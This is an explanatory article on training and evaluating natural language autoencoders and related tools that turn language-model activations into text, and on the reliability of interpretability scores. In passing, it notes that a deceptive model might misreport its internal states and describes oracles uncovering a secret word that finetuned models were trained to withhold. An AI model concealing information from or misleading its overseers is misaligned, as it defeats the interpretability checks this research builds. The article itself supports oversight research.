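# Measuring whether text explanations of model activations grow more informative over training

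## Text explanations of activations and what can be checked about them

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in the middle layers represent, and some train a second language model to describe them in plain English. The best-known method for doing this is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which the AI company Anthropic published in May 2026. Its developers train it only to write text from which another model can recover the original numbers, but they report that the text also becomes more informative during training. This is hard to check because nobody has a correct description of the numbers to compare the text with.

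### Layers, token positions and activations

Models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers). From then on, each position carries one running vector, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains. Attention moves information between positions, each block inside a layer adds an update to the vector, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the value of this running vector at one layer and one token position, and it usually contains several thousand numbers. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), among others, call this a "hidden representation".

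The running example is an extract from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) about a purge at the Korean royal court in 1519. A war minister has arrested a group of officials and then pleaded that ministers should have a say before the officials die. The text then describes the next day's cabinet meeting and breaks off partway through the name of its source, at "Annals of the Jos". The activation at that last token is a single vector. Because attention moves information forward from earlier tokens, the vector can hold traces of everything earlier in the passage, along with whatever the model has computed about the rest of the word "Joseon", though it need not hold all of this.

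Researchers write text explanations for two different kinds of object. Much of the work explains one component of a network across many texts. The component may be a neuron, but *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* points out that neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore prefer features, which are the directions into which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to decompose activations. In a typical method, described by EleutherAI, researchers collect sentences in which the feature responds strongly, list the tokens that it promotes in the model's prediction, and have a language model describe what they share. If the resulting label is "Korean royal history", the feature should also respond strongly to new passages on that subject, and anyone can test whether it does.

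An NLA explains the whole activation at one token. The vector at "Jos" may combine topic, period, register and a half-finished word, and it is specific to that position in that passage. Because the same vector doesn't recur in other texts, we can't directly test its explanation the way we would test a feature label, by checking it against more texts where the feature is active.

### From vector to text and back

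An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model, which is the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The example below shows both steps for the Joseon passage.

1. Researchers run the passage through the target model, whose weights stay frozen, and copy out the vector $h$ at the final token of a chosen layer $l$. For the three Claude models in the paper's main evaluations, that layer sits two-thirds of the way through the network.
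2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt, which casts it as a meticulous AI researcher and asks for an explanation made of four or five text snippets. One token in the prompt is a placeholder. The software discards the placeholder's embedding and inserts $h$ there, multiplied by a constant.
3. The verbalizer writes an explanation $z$ token by token, as a language model writes anything else. It receives the vector and the standing instructions, and no part of the passage.
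4. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off after layer $l$, receives $z$ inside a short prompt that presents it as a text to summarize. A learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) converts the vector at its last token into a guess, $\hat h$.
5. The software measures the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$.

Averaged over many activations and many sampled explanations, this distance is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

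$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 when the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation and 1 when it is exact. They first scale every activation to length one, so FVE measures how well the vector's direction is recovered, not its size.

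The constant in step 2 matters because the verbalizer receives a layer-$l$ activation where it would normally receive a word's embedding. For open models, the developers set the constant to roughly the 75th-percentile length of activations at that layer, which is far larger than the length of a normal embedding. They guess, but have not carefully tested, that a large vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers mostly unchanged and reaches the depth at which the weights can use it.

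### The warm start

Patchscopes, an earlier family of methods, inserts an activation into an inspection prompt and has the model describe it in words. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes the working assumption behind these methods, which is that a model needs no further finetuning to describe its own activations. This assumption failed for NLAs. When plain copies of the target model were used as verbalizers, they produced nonsensical explanations, and training that started from them was unstable.

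Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training, the warm start. They cut text snippets at random points and record the activation at the last token of each. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read the snippet and name the four or five most important features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, with attention to what the model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. They train the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

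Claude's summary of the Joseon passage has five parts. First, the title of the annals is unfinished and should end as it did in earlier mentions. Second, a narrative of dated events is moving on to the next day's meeting. Third, the passage is written in the style of a formal chronicle. Fourth, quoted dialogue may follow, since the section headings contain quotations. Fifth, the fragment "Jos" has to become "Joseon Dynasty" before a new clause can begin.

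All of this is sensible, but Claude never received the vector. It read the passage and guessed what a model might do with it. Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a replication on a small open model, remark that these guesses are in practice descriptions of the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness", that it brings unknown biases into the explanations, and that they did not study those biases carefully. To partly address this, they used mostly ordinary documents instead of chat transcripts, so that Claude would have no assistant character to second-guess.

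During the warm start, the verbalizer learns from Claude's summaries to name the topic, describe the genre and comment on the last token. The paper reports improvement relative to this baseline, from the start of the second stage.

### Reinforcement learning on the reconstruction error

In the second stage Claude's summaries drop out. The verbalizer samples an explanation, the reconstructor turns it into a vector, and the verbalizer's reward is the negative of the squared error:

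$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

For the open models, the developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several explanations of the same activation and compares their rewards. Suppose one candidate for the "Jos" vector mentions Korean annals and an unfinished proper noun, while another describes a cookery blog. If the reconstructor's output is closer to $h$ when it is given the text about annals, the update makes similar wording more likely. On the same batch, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step, with the sampled explanations as inputs and the true activations as targets. Neither update passes gradients into the other model. Nothing in this loop compares the explanation with the passage.

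The reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes, so the pair could in principle settle on any convention that works. Some early runs without the warm start collapsed into garbled text while FVE kept rising. To keep the wording stable, the developers add a KL-divergence penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The verbalizer's text keeps the style of the Claude summaries, short paragraphs with bolded topic headings, to the end of training. The developers also apply a logarithm to the reward. They introduced it to cope with outlier errors on the open model Gemma-3-27B and now suspect that they would do better without it.

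FVE rises from about 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8 in the finished NLAs. Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100s each.

### Chalnev's version, the Consistency Lens and activation oracles

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit it in their acknowledgements. In March 2026 Slava Chalnev independently published a working system in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, an interim report. Cycle consistency means that converting something to another form and back should roughly recover the original, as when a sentence is translated from language A to language B and back. Chalnev used this principle because no dataset pairs activations with their descriptions, and applied it to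 activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model.

Chalnev's design differs from Anthropic's in ways that affect the text. The warm-up used about 50,000 examples of two kinds, questions about a model's behaviour and prediction of the tokens around an activation, with no summaries by a stronger model. Training then continued with 4,000 steps of GRPO, using four candidate descriptions of at most 128 tokens per activation. The score was cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length one, squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the two scores rank reconstructions identically. The KL penalty penalised divergence from the unmodified base model.

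The descriptions often kept the gist of the source but changed its details. Where a word problem had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also fed in arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and checked whether the description contained the answer. When the answer had two digits, the description never contained the exact number, but it had the correct first digit 52% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations, recovered the first digit every time, so the activations contained information that the descriptions often missed.

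Chalnev draws two objections from this work, and both also apply to Anthropic's system. First, the reward favours any text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the original, and a good guess at the original passage does that very well without describing how the model interpreted the passage. Second, the verbalizer is a capable language model, so once it has picked up enough context to guess the problem, it can solve the problem itself and write down a result that was never in the activation. A reader cannot tell from the description whether its content was in the activation or was guessed or worked out by the verbalizer.

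Activation oracles are the supervised relative of these systems. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, define them as models trained to answer arbitrary natural-language questions about a model's activations. The prompt holds the layer number, one placeholder for each activation and a question, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder the software adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ after rescaling it to match:

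$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle then learns from roughly a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about a system prompt, such as what tone it sets for the assistant. Others are yes-or-no classification tasks. In the rest, the oracle must produce up to twenty tokens from before or after the activation. Any text can supply these last examples without human labelling.

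Such training can carry over to new cases. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models finetuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although it had never trained on activations from a finetuned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that supervised training can only use cases where somebody already knows what the activation should contain. They add that the oracle can guess from the question. If an investigator asks whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker, a "yes" is weaker evidence than an NLA explanation that mentions Russian unprompted. However, an investigator cannot direct an NLA to a particular topic.

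### What makes an explanation good

Praise for an explanation can mean at least four things. It may be informative, in that a reader can use it to answer questions about the input or the model's behaviour correctly. Its claims may be supported, meaning that the source text states or implies them. It may be faithful, a correct account of what the activation represents or does inside the target model. And it may simply be legible. Here is an invented explanation of the "Jos" activation:

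> The text is a narrative history of a political purge in Joseon Korea. War Minister Yi Jang-gon arrested the officials, and the king has already signed Jo's death warrant. The fragment "Jos" will continue as "eon Dynasty", and the model is about to list the ministers who attended the meeting.

The explanation is easy to read. It is informative on several points, because from it alone a reader could name the country, the subject and the next few letters. But the same reader would wrongly conclude that Jo's fate is settled. The sentence about the death warrant is a confabulation, because the passage never mentions a warrant and the cabinet has yet to discuss the case.

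The passage supports the sentence about the war minister, but the sentence may still be false as a description of the activation. By the time the target model reaches "Jos", its activation may no longer encode who arrested whom, and a verbalizer that recognized a famous purge of 1519 could have supplied the name from its own knowledge of Korean history. The passage neither confirms nor refutes the claim about the list of ministers, because that claim is about what the model is about to do.

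An explanation can also be faithful to the model when the text doesn't support it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations of its activations described the user as a native Russian speaker before the prompt contained any plausible sign of it. The explanations were apparently right about the model, since the developers later found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the foreign language.

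Zhang and Turner call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true", because "true" might suggest that the claim is accurate about the underlying computation, for which they have no ground truth.

### Five substitutes for an answer key

Researchers have a model's full input, its full output and every number in between, but they have no independent statement of what a given activation means. The input can't serve as one, since the activation may have lost most of it and may hold conclusions that the input never states. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, because it can draw new inferences from the whole context when it answers, and a deceptive model might give a false answer. Probes like Chalnev's can show that a particular fact is recoverable from an activation, but only when somebody has thought of the fact and collected labels for it, and a recoverable fact may play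 no part in what the model does next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's account for general readers, acknowledges that the company's researchers cannot check an explanation directly because they do not know what an activation encodes. They instead count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation.

Reconstruction is thus the first substitute, and the only one used in training. A high reconstruction score means that the text contains information the reconstructor can use, but the words may not convey that information through their ordinary meaning.

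To test informativeness, researchers build inputs for which they can anticipate what the activation should contain, then check whether a reader can get that information from the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use five such settings. In source checks, a language model splits the explanation into separate claims and checks whether the passage supports each one. This would catch the death warrant in the invented example but could not verify the model's plan to list ministers.

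Interventions come closest to testing whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers edit an explanation, feed both versions to the reconstructor and add the difference between the two vectors to the target model's activation. If the explanation was right about what the model was doing, the model's behaviour should change to match the edit. In one trial, they took an explanation of an activation from a half-written couplet, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, and checked whether the model chose a new rhyme.

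The last substitute is a human or machine judge. Most of the other substitutes also rely on one, so any bias in the judge biases the score. In the paper's study of confabulation, Claude Haiku 4.5 both extracts the claims and judges them, and the developers say that it miscategorizes some.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these instruments to reach the claim in their abstract that NLA explanations "according to our quantitative evaluations, grow more informative over training". The claim covers Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's account for general readers repeats the claim and calls the rise in informativeness more important than the improvement in reconstruction. It also warns that the explanations can be wrong, and that errors about a model's internal reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text. The paper cautions that nothing in the training objective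 requires an explanation to be readable or to have any relation in meaning to the activation. The researchers credit the warm start and the KL penalty with keeping the text interpretable. They report the rise in informativeness as an observation from three training runs, each with its own settings and budget.

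## Scoring descriptions of single neurons and features by prediction

Before NLAs, researchers mostly described single neurons and SAE features, and they had a workable way to check these descriptions. Each neuron or feature produces one number per token, and it "fires" where that number is high. Someone who has read only a correct description of the unit should be able to predict where it will fire in a new text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the goal more formally as approximating, in terms a person can understand, the function from inputs to the unit's activation. Anyone can compute the true activations on as many texts as they like and compare the predictions with them. The difficulties are choosing the test texts and turning the comparison into a score.

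### Simulation scoring

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the check by replacing the human reader with GPT-4. They applied it to neurons in GPT-2 XL. The procedure for each neuron has four steps.

1. Researchers run a large collection of texts through the target model and pick out those on which the neuron fires most strongly.
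2. They show GPT-4 these texts as tokens paired with activations, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe. GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. A language model receives the description and some further texts without their activations, and predicts the activation at every token. This is the simulation.
4. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

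EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that the explainer has described it as "the word 'stop'", and that the test text has five tokens (the activations are invented):

| | Please | don't | stop | the | music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. Subtracting the average gives (−2, −2, 6, 0, −2) for the actual values and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2) for the predicted ones. The products of matching entries sum to 60, and the squares sum to 48 and 80, so

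$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{48 \times 80}} \approx 0.97$$

This is a very high score for a description that leaves out half of what the feature responds to. On a second text, "The bus will stop here", the feature does not activate, but the simulator again predicts 10 at "stop". Adding this text lowers the correlation over all ten tokens to 0.62. If the second text had been five words without "stop", the correlation would have stayed at 0.97. The same description can therefore get an excellent or a mediocre score, depending on whether the sample includes a text that reveals the mistake.

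In practice the sample is small. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the OpenAI score uses ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. Researchers oversample strong activations because most units are inactive on most text, so a purely random sample would need to be very large to contain any activations.

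According to OpenAI's summary of the 2023 work, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8 (Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%). The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-described neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did, although scores rose with more capable explainers and when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions.

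Later pipelines moved from neurons to SAE features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that descriptions of SAE features scored significantly higher than those of neurons. They also found that descriptions written by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, scored about as well as those written by Claude Sonnet 3.5 or by a person.

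### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE for one layer can have over a hundred thousand features, and simulating them all takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed treating a description as a yes-or-no classifier instead. They argue that SAE features are zero almost everywhere, so most of the variation is between firing and not firing, and predicting the exact strength adds little.

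In detection, a language model reads the description and a whole passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. For "the word 'stop'", the model would answer yes to both the music sentence and the bus sentence, and be wrong about the second. Detection doesn't test whether the description predicts where in the passage the feature fires or how strongly, so a description that identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong word in it can still get a perfect score.

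Fuzzing retains some information about where in a passage a feature fires. The researchers mark certain tokens in each passage, and the model decides whether the feature fires on them. A passage with "stop" marked after "don't" is a correct case, and the same passage with "music" marked is a false one. Fuzzing doesn't test how strongly the feature fires, and it is less sensitive to context. Paulo and colleagues note that a description that names the right tokens but not the circumstances in which they matter can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection. They recommend using both.

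They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost \$588 by detection and \$676 by fuzzing, compared with \$3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. That form requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of closed models do not usually offer. Without them, simulation has to go token by token, which would cost \$18,700. Of the cheaper scores, fuzzing agreed most closely with simulation, and it tracked human ratings slightly better than simulation did.

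Paulo and colleagues also studied which examples to show the explainer. When shown only the strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific descriptions that missed many of the weaker ones. Examples from the whole range gave better coverage, but the descriptions could become too broad to be informative. Testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden this difference. To catch both problems, they scored each description on 100 non-firing passages and 100 firing ones, with ten from each tenth of the activation range.

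### Precision and recall

Huang and colleagues tested whether descriptions with high simulation scores are accurate. They took 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and measured the precision and recall of each description. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list twenty words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, then ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL and calculated the share of cases in which the neuron fired. For recall, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fires, had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covers them, and calculated the share covered.

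Precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. The neuron did not fire on about a third of the text that fit its description, and half of its firings were on text that did not fit. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for Wednesday in a sentence about a music class, did not fire for Thursday in a sentence about grocery shopping, and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

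The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, and a neuron may have many faint activations that nobody would want a short label to cover. These faint activations can explain only the low recall. They raise measured precision, because even a weak response to a word that fits the label counts as a success.

Huang and colleagues explain why the original score missed these errors. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but only a text containing "2001" can show it. If a fraction $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts does is

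$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For one text in a thousand, that is half a percent, so the description will almost always get a perfect score. Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines precision and recall. Some of that weakness is expected because all 300 scored in the narrow band above 0.8, but within that band the score did not help choose between descriptions.

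### Metrics that barely react to wrong descriptions

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a general test of metrics. In their example, a neuron fires on the first three of six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right label is "pet". "Animal" also has perfect recall, because it covers every picture on which the neuron fires, so recall alone cannot distinguish it from "pet". "Dog" has perfect precision, because the neuron fires on every dog, so precision alone cannot distinguish it from "pet" either.

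Oikarinen and colleagues use two sanity checks that deliberately corrupt a correct description. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the marks showing where the concept is present, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random false marks until the total number of marks doubles, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. They count a metric as passing if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

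Only five of 18 metrics passed even this very easy test: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation passed only with uniformly sampled inputs. With the usual mixture of top and random examples, its score fell in just 60% of cases when they added false labels. They then tested units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how well each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Correlation, the formula that Bills and colleagues chose, is therefore one of the best available, but top-and-random sampling makes it unreliable.

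The result also matters for detection and fuzzing, which researchers often report as an AUC, the chance that a firing example gets a higher rating than a non-firing one. AUC failed the extra-labels test, and a reversed version of it failed the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most failures to units that fire rarely, as SAE features do. If a feature fires on one text in a thousand, a description twice as broad as it should be also covers about one non-firing text in a thousand, and a random set of non-firing texts will seldom include one of these.

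### How stable the scores are in 2026

These methods are still the main way to evaluate SAE features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the methods produce consistent scores. They took about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and rescored them after changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. They treat values below 0.5 as poor and above 0.75 as good. Each cell below gives the figure for Pythia first, then the figure for Apertus.

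| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The top row is the most worrying, since a new draw from the same corpus should change nothing. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Disagreement between corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on code than on encyclopedia articles. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text.

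Fuzzing does badly even when only the wording of a description changes, which seems to conflict with the good agreement that Paulo and colleagues found between fuzzing and human ratings. The two results could both hold if fuzzing agrees with human ratings on average but is noisy for any single description. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone, and found that detection was the most stable of the scores.

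Average scores were much more stable than individual scores. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora, but the mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. A difference that large would look like a real improvement if someone compared two methods on different texts. The study tested only reliability, so it doesn't establish that the scores measure what they are meant to.

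### High scores for features of untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what a good score is evidence of. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights. A randomised copy has learned nothing about language. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 sampled features from each SAE and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

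In the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each input token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random single-layer networks.

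The control suggests that the high scores come from features that respond to particular words. A random network still starts from the same vector whenever the word "stop" appears, and its layers scramble that vector in the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to "stop". "The word 'stop'" is then a correct description of that feature, and its high score is accurate. Heap and colleagues found some support for this by measuring how many distinct tokens each feature responds to. Features of randomised models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, whereas those of trained models responded to a wider range in later layers, as expected if they represented something more abstract.

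The scores are valid measures of whether a description predicts a feature's firing, but readers have often taken them as evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues argue that an average score cannot show that SAEs capture what trained models learn, though they do not claim that SAEs miss it. They recommend running the randomised version as a routine baseline.

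### Descriptions that predict inputs but not effects

A description of the texts that make a unit fire may give no hint of how the unit affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. A reader needs both facts to guess that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

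The researchers score each description separately on what activates the feature and on how the feature affects the model's output. For the first score, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not, and the description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. For the second, the researchers force the feature to a high value while the model continues a neutral opening such as "I think", and do the same with two other features picked at random. A judge sees the description and all three sets of text and picks the set that matches, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

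For features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, descriptions based on top-activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time. Descriptions based on the tokens that the feature promotes passed 55–57% of the time, but usually did worse on the input test. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. Choosing the best of several candidate descriptions by simulation score, as the research lab Transluce does, improved input results but did not close the gap with token-based descriptions on the output test. The output test is noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, but other evidence supports its results. Huang and colleagues replaced neurons' values during a computation and found no sign that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions.

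Paulo and colleagues have an output-side score of their own. They let the model write text with and without an intervention on the feature, and measure how much more probable the description becomes to a second model that has read the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

Here $z$ is the description. A strong enough intervention makes any feature's effect obvious, so the comparison includes only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Across features, this score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. Some features that look meaningless from their inputs are easy to describe by their effects.

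### From one unit to a whole activation

None of these tests applies directly to an NLA explanation, because the vector it describes does not recur in other texts. A judge can roughly approximate precision by counting how many of the explanation's claims are false. Recall is harder to approximate, because measuring what an explanation leaves out would require a complete list of what the vector contains.

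The reconstructor is the closest counterpart to a simulator, since it also predicts activations from text alone, but it is scored by FVE instead of correlation. It predicts thousands of numbers at one token, whereas a simulator predicts one number at each of many tokens. A simulator is also an off-the-shelf model that reads the description as ordinary English. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it can come to rely on wording that would mislead a human reader.

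The sanity checks transfer more easily. Researchers can make an explanation worse, for example by replacing "Joseon Korea" with "East Asia", and see whether the score drops. They can also train an NLA on a randomised target model, using an ordinary trained model as the verbalizer. A random network's activations still contain information about the input text, so the explanations might well become more informative about the passage during training. If they improved as much as explanations of a trained target model do, the improvement would not be evidence that the explanations describe anything the target model had learned.

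Comparing an early and a late stage of training also requires the same passages, questions, judge and prompts at both stages, because simulation scores shifted considerably when only the corpus changed. Output-side testing transfers best, using edited explanations like the one that replaced "rabbit" with "mouse".

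## The reconstruction score: how much of an activation the text preserves

Researchers can calculate an NLA's reconstruction score without labels, test questions or a judge. Since training rewards the verbalizer for this score, we expect it to rise, but it is less clear what the rise implies about the text.

### Squared error and the fraction of variance explained

Raw squared error is hard to interpret because it depends on how much the activations differ from one another. If they all point in nearly the same direction, even a careless prediction will land close. FVE corrects for this by dividing the error by the variance of the activations:

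$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation over the corpus. The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always outputs $\bar h$.

Suppose the activations have length one, their variance is 0.60, and the average squared error is 0.18. Then FVE is $1 - 0.18/0.60 = 0.70$. If the reconstructions also have length one, the squared error equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the mean cosine is $1 - 0.18/2 = 0.91$.

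In this example, a cosine of 0.91 and an FVE of 0.70 describe the same reconstructions. The cosine sounds better, but a reconstructor could get much of it without using the explanation. For vectors of length one, the variance equals $1 - \lVert\bar h\rVert^2$, so the mean activation here has length $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$. A reconstructor that always output the mean direction would get an average cosine of 0.63.

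FVE has more than one version. In *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, the independent developer ceselder uses the variance as the denominator, as Anthropic does, and warns that using a "mean-norm" baseline instead would raise the score by about ten points. That baseline is apparently the error from predicting the mean scaled to length one. In the invented example, this error is $2 - 2 \times 0.63 = 0.74$, so the same reconstructions would score 0.76 instead of 0.70.

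### Cosine rescaled against mismatched activations

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, adjusts the cosine in another way. He pairs reconstructions with the wrong activations, takes the mean cosine of these mismatched pairs as a floor, and rescales:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A score of 0 means a reconstruction is no closer to its own activation than to a different one, and a score of 1 means it is exact. In the invented example, if the reconstructions average to the mean activation, the floor is $\lVert\bar h\rVert^2 = 0.40$ and the rescaled score is $(0.91 - 0.40)/0.60 = 0.85$.

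This is higher than the FVE because the two scales have different zero points. Reconstructions that score 0 on Dingeto's scale are specific but wrong, which is worse than always predicting the mean. In the example, they would have a squared error of 1.2 and an FVE of −1, so an FVE of 0 is halfway up Dingeto's scale.

Published scores can be hard to compare, even for a single checkpoint. The NLA that Anthropic's researchers released for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B has an FVE of 0.752 on its model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, by kitft. Dingeto gives it 0.84 on his scale. The model card *nla phi4 universal av v2* lists it at 0.769, a cosine calculated after subtracting the mean activation. The texts also differ, since the FVE was measured on the training mixture of chats and web pages and Dingeto used only web text. None of these scores is comparable to the raw cosine of 0.942 on the card for a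 Qwen3-4B reconstructor, *nla qwen3 4b universal ar*, because that cosine includes the contribution of the shared mean.

### How FVE rises during training

As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train their NLAs, FVE rises from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Each doubling of the steps therefore adds about the same amount. If going from 100 to 200 steps adds 0.04, going from 800 to 1,600 also adds about 0.04 but takes eight times as many additional steps. For Gemma-3-27B, a day and a half of reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The logarithmic growth can't continue indefinitely, since FVE cannot exceed 1.

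Other groups have obtained similar curves. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran the recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and reached a score of about 0.75. The run ceselder reports in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* started at 0.53 and converged near 0.78 after 800 steps.

ceselder's Gemma-4 run went less well. FVE rose from 0.33 to between 0.51 and 0.55 by step 200, then stayed there until training stopped at step 500. Those figures come from only 20 held-out prompts, with an uncertainty of about five points, and on fresh training batches the final score was about 0.44. ceselder attributes the difference to an unusually easy set of prompts. The same developer also measured how well the warm-started reconstructor did with Claude's summaries, and it reached 0.58. Those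 summaries, which Claude wrote without seeing any activation, preserved at least as much of the activation as the verbalizer's text did after reinforcement learning.

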